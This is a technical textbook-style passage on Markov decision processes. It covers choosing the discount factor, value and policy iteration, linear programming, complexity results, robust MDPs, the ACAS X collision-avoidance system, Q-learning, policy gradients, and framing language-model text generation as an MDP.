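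Economists widely use variable discount factors. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) treats the discount factor as a variable in the model, with its own equation specifying how it can depend on other variables. This is useful for modeling a risk that changes with the weather, for example, but the designer has to justify many numbers instead of one.

### A procedure for choosing and testing γ

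1. Write down what γ stands for. If it is a time preference or a survival rate, estimate it per hour or per day and convert it to the length of a step. Then calculate the weight of a reward at some delay that people understand, such as a month, and ask them whether it seems right.

2. If γ would only keep a sum finite, try to do without it. For a task that really ends, use the undiscounted total. For one that doesn't, use average reward, or a γ above the Blackwell discount factor if waste at the start matters.

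3. If the algorithm needs a smaller γ, record it separately as a planning factor. Compare the resulting policies by the original criterion, since values calculated with different discount factors aren't comparable.

4. Solve the problem again for a range of discount factors, spaced so that the horizon roughly doubles each time, and note where the policy changes. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) shows how much can change between two values that look similar. It compared an agent that values information with one that plans only for reward. On two of the three tasks, the first agent had no advantage at γ = 0.9 or 0.95, but at 0.99 it succeeded more often by 7 and 22 percentage points.

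5. Don't rely on the grid alone. In one of Samiei and colleagues' examples, an agent can take 10 now, or else get 50 one step later and lose 50 the step after. The second option is better only for γ between 0.28 and 0.72, so a designer who tried 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99 would never see it chosen. In a small model the designer can solve for the crossing points exactly.

6. Vary the transition probabilities at the same time. If a delivery leaves the battery charged with probability p, the robot should dock when low if γ > 1/(1+p). For p between 0.4 and 0.6, the threshold lies between 0.71 and 0.63. So γ = 0.9 is safe, while γ = 0.7 gives the right policy for p = 0.5 and the wrong one for p = 0.4.

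7. Run the policy from every kind of starting state for much longer than the effective horizon, and add up the rewards or costs without discounting. An agent that is stuck at position 0 shows up at once in this test, although its discounted cost looks perfectly reasonable.

8. If the policy changes close to the chosen γ, describe both behaviours to the people affected and let them choose. A building manager may have no opinion about 0.65 versus 0.7, but will probably have one about whether the robot should ever recharge.

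## Computing the best policy from a known model

A designer who has specified the states, actions, rewards and discount factor, and knows the transition probabilities, can compute the best policy. For the delivery robot, we guessed a policy and checked it against the Bellman optimality equation, but that only works for tiny problems. With 50 states and two actions in each, there are 2⁵⁰ deterministic stationary policies, about a thousand trillion. The standard methods don't need to try them all, because discounting makes errors in the values shrink.

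### Why there is exactly one answer

Let V be any list of numbers with one entry per state, right or wrong. The Bellman optimality operator T turns it into a new list:

(TV)(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

This is the most the agent could expect if it acted for one step and then received V(s′) as a final reward. A list solves the optimality equation if T leaves it unchanged.

Now take two lists, V and U, and let D be the largest gap between them in any state. The lecture notes *MDP Basics* prove that the gap between TV and TU is at most γD. The argument has two steps:

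1. Fix a state and an action. The reward is the same for both lists, so it cancels. What remains is γ times an average of the gaps V(s′) − U(s′). No gap is larger than D, so the average isn't either, and the two brackets differ by at most γD.
2. If no action's number changes by more than γD, the largest of them can't change by more than γD, even if a different action now comes first. This holds in every state.

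Mathematicians call such an operator a contraction. If V and U both solve the optimality equation, T leaves both unchanged, so D ≤ γD. Since γ is below 1, D must be 0, so there is at most one solution. A solution exists because we can start with any list and apply T repeatedly. Each change is at most γ times the one before, so the changes have a finite sum and the list converges to a limit, V∗, that T leaves unchanged.

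The best policy takes, in each state, an action that attains the maximum in the Bellman optimality equation when V∗ is on the right-hand side. V∗ then satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation for this policy. That equation also has only one solution, so V∗ is the policy's value from every starting state.

No policy can do better than V∗ by remembering the past or choosing actions at random. Suppose such a policy acts for n steps and then receives C, the highest possible return, in place of all later rewards. With one step to go, it can expect at most TC, and with two steps to go, at most T(TC). Its history doesn't help, because the next state depends only on the present state and action, and choosing at random can't beat choosing the best action. So its return is at most the result of applying T to C n times, which falls to V∗ as n grows.

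Each part of the argument needs an assumption:

| Part of the argument | Assumption |
|---|---|
| one value per state is enough | Markov property; rewards and probabilities don't change with the date |
| some action attains the maximum | finitely many actions, for example |
| averaging can't widen a gap | probabilities add up to 1 |
| T shrinks every gap | γ is below 1 |
| there is a highest possible return C | rewards have an upper limit |

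If the robot had infinitely many actions, all leading to the same state, with rewards of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, each action would be worse than the next and there would be no best policy. If γ were 1, adding 5 to every entry of V would add 5 to every entry of TV, so applying T repeatedly would never shrink the gap between V and the shifted copy. Adding any constant to a solution would also give another solution, so if there were one, there would be infinitely many.

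This result is a large part of why the model became standard, because a designer can ignore every policy that uses memory or randomness and doesn't need to know where the agent will start.

### Value iteration

The proof doubles as a method. Value iteration starts with any list, usually zeros, and applies T until the numbers stop changing much. Each application is a sweep through all the states. For the robot with γ = 0.9:

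| Sweep | V(charged) | V(low) | Best action when low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | deliver slowly |
| 2 | 3.35 | 1.90 | deliver slowly |
| 3 | 4.36 | 3.02 | dock |
| 4 | 5.32 | 3.93 | dock |
| 10 | 9.29 | 7.91 | dock |
| 68 | 13.78 | 12.40 | dock |

In the second sweep, slow delivery on a low battery is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 and docking is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. In the third, slow delivery is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71 and docking is worth 0.9 × 3.35 = 3.02, so docking becomes the better choice. The values after n sweeps from zero are the best discounted totals an agent can get with n steps left. A robot with two steps left has time for only one delivery after docking, and that delivery is worth less than two slow ones.

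The policy is the best one from the third sweep on, although the values at that point are still less than a third of their final size. Both values come within 0.01 of their final size after 68 sweeps.

Cesa-Bianchi (2025) shows in *Discounted MDP* that if rewards and starting values lie between −1 and 1, the error of value iteration after n sweeps is at most (1/(1−γ) + 1)γⁿ. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 therefore takes 67 sweeps at γ = 0.9, 918 at γ = 0.99 and about 11,500 at γ = 0.999. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, but each sweep takes longer when there are more of them.

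### When to stop, and what an error costs

A designer who doesn't know V∗ can't measure the error directly, but can see how much the last sweep changed the values. Suppose the largest change was δ, and let E be the largest remaining error. The previous list was wrong by at most E + δ, and the last sweep shrank that error by a factor of γ or better, so E ≤ γ(E + δ). Rearranging gives

E ≤ γδ/(1−γ)

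The multiplier is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. In the robot's third sweep, the largest change was 1.115, so the error is at most 10.04. The actual error is 9.43. Stopping when the values barely change is therefore risky at a high γ. At γ = 0.99, the error can be as large as 0.99 when the largest change is only 0.01.

What usually matters is how good the resulting policy is. A policy is greedy for a list V if it always takes the action that looks best when V supplies the future values. Suppose V is wrong by at most ε in every state, and let L be the most that its greedy policy loses compared with V∗. Replacing V∗ by V in the optimality equation changes the result by at most γε. The greedy policy attains the maximum for V, so we can drop the maximum and follow the policy. Replacing V by the policy's true values then changes the result by at most γ(ε + L), because those values are within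 L of V∗ and V is within ε of it. So L ≤ γε + γ(ε + L), and

L ≤ 2γε/(1−γ)

This is 18ε at γ = 0.9 and 198ε at γ = 0.99.

The loss can be exactly this large in the robot example. Suppose the designer's value for a charged battery is 0.134 too low and the value for a low battery is 0.134 too high. Docking and slow delivery then look equally good on a low battery. If the designer breaks the tie in favour of slow delivery, the robot never docks again and loses 2.41, which is 18 × 0.134. With any smaller error it would lose nothing, because docking would still look better. At γ = 0.99 the same thing happens with an error of 0.164. The value of a low battery is then 132.4, so an error of about an eighth of one percent makes the robot lose almost a quarter of its return.

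A similar argument gives a stopping rule for value iteration. If the last sweep changed the values by at most δ, the greedy policy loses at most 2γδ/(1−γ). To guarantee a loss below 0.01, the designer should continue until δ is below about 0.00056 at γ = 0.9, or 0.00005 at γ = 0.99. This rule is often far too cautious. For example, the robot's policy was already optimal at the third sweep.

### Policy iteration

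Most sweeps of value iteration only refine the values after the policy has stopped changing. Howard's policy iteration updates the policy directly. It computes the exact values of the current policy by solving the linear Bellman equations, then switches every state to the action that is best under those values, and repeats until no action changes.

The robot's starting policy is to deliver when charged and deliver slowly when low, which gives the charged state a value of 11.82 and the low state a value of 10. Docking on a low battery is worth 0.9 × 11.82 = 10.64, which is more than 10, so the policy switches to docking in that state. When the robot is charged, delivering is still better, at 11.82 against 10.64 for docking. The new policy raises the values to 13.79 for charged and 12.41 for low. Another check finds no improvement, so the method stops with the exact answer after one switch.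 Starting from the policy that docks in both states, it would need two rounds of improvement.

Switching to the new actions can't lower the value of any state. If taking them for one step and then returning to the old policy is at least as good as the old policy in every state, then taking them for two steps is at least as good as taking them for one, and so on for any number of steps. Each round therefore either raises the value of at least one state or ends the method. There are finitely many deterministic policies and none can repeat, so the method always finishes.

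A round of policy iteration takes more computation than a sweep of value iteration. With S states and A actions, Cesa-Bianchi counts on the order of AS² operations for a sweep of value iteration and AS² + S³ for a round of policy iteration, where the S³ term comes from solving the linear equations. With 1,000 states and ten actions, that is about 10 million operations against about a billion. But policy iteration often needs far fewer rounds, and if both methods start from the same values, it is at least as close to V∗ as value iteration after every round.

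### Linear programming

The third method hands the whole problem to a solver for linear programmes, which maximise or minimise a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. The optimality equation contains a maximum, which isn't linear. But a number is at least as large as a maximum exactly when it is at least as large as every item in the list, so one equation can become several inequalities. For the robot, the programme is to make V(charged) + V(low) as small as possible, subject to

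- V(charged) ≥ 2 + 0.45 V(charged) + 0.45 V(low)
- V(charged) ≥ 0.9 V(charged)
- V(low) ≥ 1 + 0.9 V(low)
- V(low) ≥ 0.9 V(charged)

There is one inequality for each state and action. Any list V that satisfies them all is at least as large as TV, and applying T repeatedly can only lower it further, towards V∗. So V∗ is the smallest list that satisfies the inequalities, and the solver returns its values, 13.79 and 12.41. Any positive weights on the states would give the same answer.

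Every linear programme has a twin, its dual, with the same optimal total. Here the unknowns of the dual are the discounted occupancies d(s, a) of the state-action pairs. In Cesa-Bianchi's version, the solver maximises

Σ r(s, a) d(s, a)

with no d below zero, and for every state s′

Σₐ d(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) d(s, a)

where μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The second condition is the recursion that gave the robot's occupancies earlier, now with the policy left open. For a robot that starts with a low battery, the solver returns the same 6.21 normal deliveries and 3.79 dockings, with a total of 12.41. To read off the policy, divide the occupancy of each action by the total for its state. A state that the agent never visits has a total of zero, so the designer should give every state some starting probability if the policy is to cover them all.

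In the two solutions, an action has positive occupancy only if its inequality holds with equality. Slow delivery on a low battery is worth 12.17, which is 0.24 less than the value of the low-battery state, 12.41. Its inequality is therefore strict, and its occupancy is zero.

In this form, the earlier limit of five noisy deliveries takes only one more line, d(charged, deliver) ≤ 5.

### How the work grows with the problem

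Linear programming solves an MDP in polynomial time for any discount factor, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. That length includes the digits of the rewards and probabilities, so the guarantee allows more steps when the same problem is written with longer numbers. An algorithm is strongly polynomial if the number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a polynomial in the number of states and actions alone.

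Ye (2011), in *The Simplex and Policy-Iteration Methods Are Strongly Polynomial for the Markov Decision Problem*, proved that policy iteration is strongly polynomial when γ is fixed. The same is true of the simplex method, the classic way to solve linear programmes, if it follows a rule by George Dantzig. In an MDP, Dantzig's rule compares all states and actions, makes the one switch with the largest gain under the current values, and then recalculates the values. Howard's policy iteration instead switches the action in every state where those values show a gain, before recalculating.

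Ye's guarantee gets weaker as γ approaches 1. *The Simplex Method is Strongly Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Post and Ye, 2015) removes the dependence on γ for Dantzig's rule in deterministic problems, where each action has only one possible next state. With n states and m actions, the rule needs at most on the order of n³m² log²n switches. Post and Ye couldn't extend the proof to policy iteration and left the question open.

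There was reason to expect Howard policy iteration to need few rounds. Asadi, Chatterjee and de Raaij (2025) noted in *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* that the method works well in experiments. They also cited a conjecture that, for deterministic problems with average reward, it never needs more rounds than there are state-action pairs. In their own worst case, the number of rounds grew far more slowly than exponentially.

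*Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, September 2026) settled the question by constructing deterministic discounted problems with at most two actions per state in which Howard's method takes exponentially many rounds. Some states represent the digits of a binary number, with one action standing for 0 and the other for 1. The method has to go through the numbers in increasing order, and each increase of one takes five rounds. By the paper's formulas, a three-digit counter has 363 states and takes at least 30 rounds, while a twenty-digit counter has 2,369 states and takes over five million.

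Howard's method goes wrong because it chooses each state's new action on the assumption that the other states will keep their old ones, but then switches them all together. Dantzig's rule recalculates after each switch, and on a four-digit counter it can turn the digits on one after another. Zhong and Ye call the difference a "price" of algorithmic anarchy. Stopping early doesn't avoid the problem, since even halving the initial shortfall can take exponentially many rounds. Restricting the rewards to whole numbers from 0 to 88 doesn't avoid it either, although the growth is then somewhat slower. With average reward and up to four actions per state, Zhong and Ye again found exponential growth, which refutes the conjecture, and they proved that a version of Dantzig's rule stays strongly polynomial.

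This doesn't contradict Ye's earlier theorem, because the counters require discount factors extremely close to 1. Even the smallest has an effective horizon of more than 10²¹⁸ steps. At γ = 0.99, with rewards between −1 and 1, the contraction guarantees that policy iteration gets within 0.01 of the best values in fewer than a thousand rounds, however many states there are. Policy iteration therefore remains usable for ordinary discount factors. The risk of slow convergence is greater for a designer who raises γ towards 1 to ensure a Blackwell optimal policy. In most real problems, though, the obstacle is that there are too many states for even one sweep.

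### When the probabilities are only estimates

All these methods treat the transition probabilities as exact. A robust MDP replaces each estimated probability with a range and looks for the policy that does best in the worst case. The Bellman operator becomes

(TV)(s) = maxₐ min_p [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′) V(s′) ]

where p runs over all the distributions that the ranges allow for that state and action. Taking a minimum can't widen a gap any more than taking a maximum can, so the operator is still a contraction and the optimal robust values are unique.

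Suppose the probability that a delivery leaves the robot's battery charged is between 0.4 and 0.6. A charged battery is worth more than a low one, so the worst case is 0.4. The robot should still dock when low, but the guaranteed value of a charged battery is 12.99 instead of 13.79. With γ = 0.7, docking is optimal at 0.5 but not at 0.4, so the robust policy is not to dock.

Policy iteration is harder to analyse here because the worst case is chosen from infinitely many distributions, and even the set's corner points can be exponentially many. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, January 2026) solved an open problem by proving that a robust form of policy iteration is strongly polynomial for a fixed discount factor. The improvement step avoids listing the corners by sorting the possible next states by value and shifting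 as much probability as the ranges allow from the best states to the worst. Aletheia, an AI mathematics agent that Google DeepMind built on Gemini Deep Think, independently found a stronger form of one of the paper's theorems.

The result applies when every state-action pair has its own separate range. If one faulty sensor has distorted all the estimates in the same direction, this treatment is too pessimistic, because it allows every error to take its worst value at once.

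### Avoiding collisions in the air

Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft and alerts pilots to climb or descend if there is a risk of collision. Engineers wrote its rules by hand over decades, and the rules became so complicated that they are hard to change. A newer system, ACAS X, began when researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, working for the US Federal Aviation Administration, described the problem as an MDP and used a computer to work out the rules.

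Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, describe a prototype that makes a decision every second. Its simplest version has five state variables:

| Variable | Possible values |
|---|---|
| altitude of the other aircraft relative to one's own | 21, from −1,000 to 1,000 feet |
| own rate of climb | 21, from −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute |
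| the other aircraft's rate of climb | 21, over the same range |
| time until the aircraft are closest | 41, from 0 to 40 seconds |
| current advice, and seconds until the pilot responds | 23 |

Multiplying these gives 8.7 million states. The state needs the last variable because pilots take a few seconds to react, so the same positions and speeds could otherwise lead to different futures. The actions are to stay silent, advise a climb or descent, and later strengthen or reverse that advice.

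The objective is to minimise cost. A near mid-air collision, which in this version means passing within 100 feet vertically, costs 1. A first alert costs 0.01, a reversal 0.01 and a strengthening 0.009, while each second without an alert subtracts 0.0001. Ignoring reversals, strengthenings and the per-second reduction, a first alert is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a near collision by more than one percentage point. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say they chose these numbers somewhat arbitrarily. They also varied the cost of an alert from 0 to 1 to show how much safety each level of alerting would provide.

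The model has no discount factor, but the total cost is finite because each encounter ends when the aircraft are closest and the time left is part of the state. The computer starts with the states at zero seconds, uses their costs to calculate those at one second, and works backwards. This took less than a minute on one processor and produced a 263-megabyte table of the expected cost of every available action in every state.

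The table led to some behaviour that TCAS doesn't have. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude but still far apart, the new logic waits until it is clearer which will end up higher before advising a climb or descent. It also gives no alert in the last five seconds, because this version assumes pilots take exactly five seconds to respond to a first alert, so a later one would only add cost. In one example, descending had an expected cost of 0.012, giving no alert 0.013 and climbing 0.020, so the system advised a descent.

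In a million simulated head-on encounters, the new logic had 3 near collisions and TCAS had 169. The new logic also gave fewer alerts (690,406 against 994,317) and reversed its advice less often (about 9,600 times against 197,000), but it strengthened its advice more than twice as often. The comparison is biased towards the new logic because the simulated aircraft moved exactly as in its model. The researchers called it a stress test, not an estimate of performance in real airspace.

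*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports broader tests of a later version, using radar recordings and realistic simulations. Computing this version's table took about ten minutes, and storing it took about 300 megabytes. Compared with TCAS, the system reduced the risk of collision by 47% and the number of alerts by 40%. But it gave 38% more alerts when aircraft approached parallel runways, because the model didn't include such approaches. More computation wouldn't have fixed this, since the table was already close to the best policy for that model.

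In flight, the sensors are noisy, so the system keeps a belief, as in a POMDP. For each action, it averages the costs in the table, weighted by the belief's probabilities, and it chooses the action with the lowest average. This shortcut assumes all uncertainty will disappear after the next step, so the system never chooses an action to learn something. The shortcut works well enough when the sensors report every second whatever the aircraft does.

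Putting the table into aircraft has taken much longer than computing it. According to an FAA briefing, a technical standard for ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, had been in force since February 2020, but nobody had yet applied for certification. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) later drafted rules to permit aircraft with either the old logic or ACAS Xa. FlightGlobal reports that European legislation now gives aircraft with ACAS Xa access to European airspace.

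## Learning a policy from experience

Engineers could compute a policy for the collision-avoidance system because they had a model of how aircraft move. Such a model is often unavailable, but an agent can still find the best policy by trying actions and updating its estimate of each action's value.

### Q-learning

Q-learning is the best-known way to do this, and it follows from the Bellman optimality equation. V∗(s′) is the largest action value in s′, so the equation can be written as

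Q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q∗(s′, a′)

The transition probabilities appear only in the sum, which is an average over next states. When the agent takes a in s, it sees one next state, which occurs with exactly those probabilities. So if Q is the agent's current estimate, r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is on average what the right-hand side would give for Q. A single sample is noisy, so the agent moves its estimate only part of the way towards it:

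Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

The step size η, also called the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose all the robot's estimates start at 0, with η = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. It delivers on a full battery, earns 2 and ends with a low battery. The sample is 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2, so Q(charged, deliver) rises from 0 to 1. Then it docks, which earns nothing but leads to a full battery, where the best estimate is now 1. The sample is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so Q(low, dock) rises to 0.45. The estimate for docking rises despite the zero reward because the second update passes back part of the value learned in the first.

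If the agent keeps a separate table entry for each state and action, the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, the estimates converge to Q∗ under two conditions:

- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each entry, the step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.

A robot that always takes the action with the highest estimate can violate the first condition. If it tries slow delivery before docking, its estimate for slow delivery rises to 0.5 while its estimate for docking stays at 0. The robot then delivers slowly forever. Its estimate for slow delivery climbs to 10, and it never learns that docking is worth 12.41. To avoid this, learning agents usually take a random action some of the time.

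The second condition lets an estimate move as far as it has to while the noise averages out. A step size of 1/n on the nth visit satisfies it, but learning can be very slow. For a robot that always delivers slowly, with γ = 0.9, each update multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 0.1/n. It takes about 530 deliveries for the estimate to get halfway to the true value of 10, and about 540,000 for it to reach 7.5. With a step size of 1/(1 + (1−γ)n), it takes 10 deliveries to get halfway and 30 to reach 7.5. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2021) lists an earlier bound for the 1/n rule that contains the factor 2^(1/(1−γ)), which is about 1,000 at γ = 0.9 and 10³⁰ at γ = 0.99.

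### Why a neural network can break the guarantee

A table is impossible when the state is a camera image, so designers use a neural network that takes the state as input and estimates the Q values. Updating the network's weights for one state also changes the estimates for many others, possibly including the next state, whose value the agent has just used to compute its target.

Suppose a network has a single weight w. Its estimated values are w for docking on a low battery and 2w for the best action on a full battery. If the training data contain only dockings on a low battery, each update moves w towards 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, and this target rises faster than w does. With η = 0.1, w grows by 8% per update. Starting from 1, it passes 20 after 39 updates, although no policy can earn more than 20.

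This can't happen with a table. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) prove that with rewards between 0 and 1, tabular estimates that start between 0 and 1/(1−γ) stay in that range. The Bellman operator shrinks the largest error, but fitting a network to the result can increase it again.

Some convergence guarantees still hold when the estimates are approximate. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, note that when an agent only evaluates the policy it is following, the standard method converges if the estimates are linear in the weights. With nonlinear estimates, such as a neural network's, it can diverge. The one-weight example is linear, but its data don't come from following a policy, because they leave out everything that happens when the battery is full.

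Bista describes two common remedies. Experience replay stores past transitions and trains on random samples of them, so successive updates are less alike. A target network is an older copy of the network that supplies the value of the next state and changes only occasionally. Both often help, but neither restores the guarantee. In the example, a target network only slows the growth, because w still moves towards 1.8 times its old value after each update to the copy.

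### What a longer horizon costs

Even when the agent stores its values in a table, learning gets harder as γ approaches 1. The analysis is simplest when the agent has a simulator that can sample the next state for any state and action. Chen and colleagues show how many samples the agent needs in this setting, using an example that could describe a robot that earns 1 per step until it breaks down permanently. If the robot survives each step with probability p, its value is 1/(1−γp).

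The agent has to estimate p. In the hardest cases, the robot breaks down about once per effective horizon, so 1−p is roughly proportional to 1−γ. An error of α in p then changes the value by roughly α/(1−γ)². To get the value right to within ε, the agent therefore needs p to within about ε(1−γ)². With N samples, the typical error in p is √(p(1−p)/N), and p(1−p) is about 1−γ. Solving for N gives, apart from a constant,

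N ≈ 1 / ((1−γ)³ ε²)

In the worst case, any method needs at least this many samples for each state and action. Estimating the transition probabilities and then planning with them needs no more than this for any MDP, apart from logarithmic factors.

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore multiplies the number of samples needed by about 1,000. With the breakdown rates that Chen and colleagues use, a typical error of 1 requires about 90 samples at γ = 0.9 (one breakdown in 27 steps) and 104,000 at γ = 0.99 (one in 297). But the robot's value also rises from 7.5 to 75. If the designer keeps the error at the same percentage of the value, allowing 10 instead of 1 at γ = 0.99, the number of samples grows only about tenfold.

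The cubic growth also depends on the worst-case problem changing with γ. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, prove that for a fixed problem the requirement grows only with the square of the horizon, so the same increase in γ multiplies it by about 100. The multiplier in their bound depends on the largest difference between the relative values h, which is 4/3 for the delivery robot, and on the longest average time an agent can spend in states it will eventually leave for good. In the breakdown example, this time rises from 27 steps at γ = 0.9 to 297 at γ = 0.99, which accounts for the third power of the horizon.

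*Optimal Sample Complexity of Stable Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that the number of samples needed must grow with the square of the horizon, even if the starting state soon stops affecting the process. But if we ignore errors that shift all Q values equally, the main term in that number doesn't grow with the horizon. These errors don't change which action looks best. Learning a good policy still takes a number of samples that grows with the square of the horizon, because a small mistake in comparing actions can reduce the agent's reward at every step.

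Q-learning needs more samples than the best methods. Li and colleagues prove that its worst-case sample requirement grows with the fourth power of the horizon, so raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by about 10,000. They construct a problem with only four states and two actions where Q-learning is this slow. If each state has only one action, the requirement grows with the cube of the horizon.

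The extra factor comes from the maximum in the update, which tends to pick estimates that are too high. Suppose the robot's estimates for a low battery are each too high or too low by 1, independently and with equal probability. The true values are 12.41 for docking and 12.17 for slow delivery, but the larger estimate averages 12.85. The update then passes this excess on to other states. Variants of Q-learning that reduce the noise can reach the cube for small errors. According to Chen and colleagues, it is an open question whether a method without a model can match planning at every sample size while using less memory.

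### Policy gradients and the missing discount

Instead of learning Q and acting on it, an agent can adjust its policy directly. A policy gradient method gives the policy adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a network, and changes them in the direction that increases the expected return J fastest. For the discounted return, that direction is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Q^π(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

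The last factor is the change in θ that makes the action more likely, and Q scales that change. Q discounts the rewards that follow an action, and γᵗ discounts the state in which the agent took it, so each state counts in proportion to its discounted occupancy.

Most software leaves out the factor γᵗ because with it the agent would learn little from late actions. At γ = 0.99, an action 459 steps into an episode would have less than 1% of the weight of the first one. Nota and Thomas checked eight popular algorithms and found that all of them omitted the factor, but only one of the eight papers said so.

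They also proved that the resulting update need not be the gradient of anything. In their example, the agent earns 1 if it makes the right choice in two successive states. If it does so with probabilities p₁ and p₂, each with its own parameter, then J = γp₁p₂. Write p₁′ and p₂′ for how fast the probabilities change with their parameters:

| | Change to first parameter | Change to second parameter |
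|---|---|---|
| true gradient | γp₁′p₂ | γp₁p₂′ |
| common update | γp₁′p₂ | p₁p₂′ |

For the gradient of a smooth function, differentiating the first entry by the second parameter gives the same result as differentiating the second entry by the first. For the common update, these derivatives are γp₁′p₂′ and p₁′p₂′, which differ whenever γ is below 1.

The update can even lead to the worst policy. In another of their examples, γ is 0 and one parameter sets the probability of action A in every state. The first choice gives a reward of 1 for A and −1 for B. The second gives −2 for A and 2 for B, but A then leads to a reward of 100 and B to −100. Always choosing A is best whether or not the designer discounts. The common update gives both choices full weight but ignores the later rewards of 100 and −100, so the agent learns to choose B.

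*Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that, despite the omission, the common update still reaches the best return if the policy has separate parameters for every state, under standard assumptions about which states the agent visits. Weighting the states differently can change how fast the policy learns, but not which action is better in each state. For policies with shared parameters, the paper shows that the gap between the two updates shrinks at least in proportion to 1−γ as γ approaches 1. In its neural network experiments, the common update sometimes learned faster than the corrected one at lower discount factors.

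Shared parameters can still cause trouble in very simple problems. *Finite-Time Analysis of Importance-Corrected Momentum Actor-Critic over a Markovian Trajectory* (2026) gives an example in which the state is the agent's last action. Action 1 has a reward of 0.25 if the last action was also 1 and −0.75 otherwise, while action 0 always has a reward of 0. With γ = 0.5 and a 50% chance of action 1 in both states, the true gradient is −1/16, so the agent should choose action 1 less often, but the common update is zero. If the chance is between 50% and 75%, the common update and the true gradient have opposite signs.

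An agent trained this way may therefore not be maximising the discounted return its designers specified. Anyone who explains its behaviour by that return should first check which update was used to train it.

### Planning against learning on a grid

Georgiev and colleagues measured the effort of learning and planning at the same time. Their robot had to find the lowest-cost route through a grid with obstacles, where the outcome of every move was certain. One method explored the whole grid first and then ran Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds lowest-cost paths by processing states in order of cost. The other method was Q-learning with a step size of 1.

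On a representative grid, exploring and planning took 0.0025 seconds on average and Q-learning took 0.334, about 135 times as long. Q-learning also needed about 23 times as many moves. These figures are for its fastest setting, in which it always took the action that looked best and never learned the correct values of all states. With enough random moves to learn them all, it took about 250 times as long as planning.

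The factor of 135 somewhat overstates planning's speed advantage, because Q-learning had the right value for the starting state after 0.172 seconds and then kept running. If we count only the time up to that point, the factor is about 69. The advantage also depends on every move having a fixed outcome, which makes trying a move once enough, so Q-learning wastes time by repeating it.

When one move in a thousand slipped, value iteration took 0.22 seconds on the same grid, and the fastest Q-learning setting that got every value right took 0.66 seconds. Q-learning therefore took three times as long, although the paper's text describes the gap as about a hundredfold. Value iteration was also given the exact probabilities. When one move in a hundred slipped, Q-learning no longer got every value right, even after 10,000 episodes. The step sizes in these runs were constant and large, so the second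 convergence condition didn't hold.

Learning without a model is the right choice when a model is too hard to build or too large to store. A Q table is far smaller than a full table of transition probabilities because it doesn't need an entry for every pair of states. Learning without a model also suits an agent whose surroundings keep changing, or one that sees images and can't list its states. If there are few states and the agent can try each action often enough, it is usually better to estimate a model and plan with it. The designer can then reuse the model when the reward changes.

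### Signs of a badly chosen γ

When training goes badly, the curves and values give some clues about which way to move γ:

| What the designer sees | γ may be | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Q values above R/(1−γ), where R is the largest reward | too high | no policy can earn that much, so the estimates are feeding on their own errors |
| estimated values well above the discounted returns the agent actually gets | too high | the maximum favours overestimates, and a long horizon accumulates them |
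| values that keep climbing long after the agent's score has levelled off | too high | distant rewards take many updates to reach earlier states |
| repeated runs that disagree about the best action | too high | the gap between actions is small compared with the values |
| a discounted return that rises while the undiscounted total falls | too low | the agent is giving up later rewards for earlier ones |
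| nearly equal values in all states far from a large reward | too low | the reward has almost no weight at that distance |

The difference in value between actions can be very small. For the robot at γ = 0.99, an error of about an eighth of one percent in the values is enough to hide the advantage of docking when the battery is low.

Other mistakes can produce the same signs. A large step size also makes runs disagree, and recording time limits as real endings has the same effect as a low γ. A better test is to train several agents with half and twice the effective horizon, then compare them on the total reward the designer cares about.

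This comparison matters most when γ is too low, because training can then look perfect. At γ = 0.6, the robot quickly learns that slow delivery is worth 2.5, and its discounted returns match that estimate exactly. The only sign of the problem is that the robot earns 1 per step when it could earn 4/3.

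## Training language models as sequential decision makers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Early tokens affect what can sensibly come later, and a grader often scores only the finished text. Researchers who train these models by reinforcement learning therefore usually describe writing as an MDP.

### Text as a Markov decision process

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of such training, set out the standard version:

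| Part of the MDP | In text generation |
|---|---|
| state | the prompt and all the tokens so far |
| action | the next token |
| transition | append that token to the text |
| reward | usually 0 until the end, then a score for the whole response |
| policy | the model, which gives a probability to every possible next token |
| episode | one response, up to an end marker or a length limit |

The score might be 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. With that reward and no discounting, the value of a half-written solution is the probability that the model will finish it correctly.

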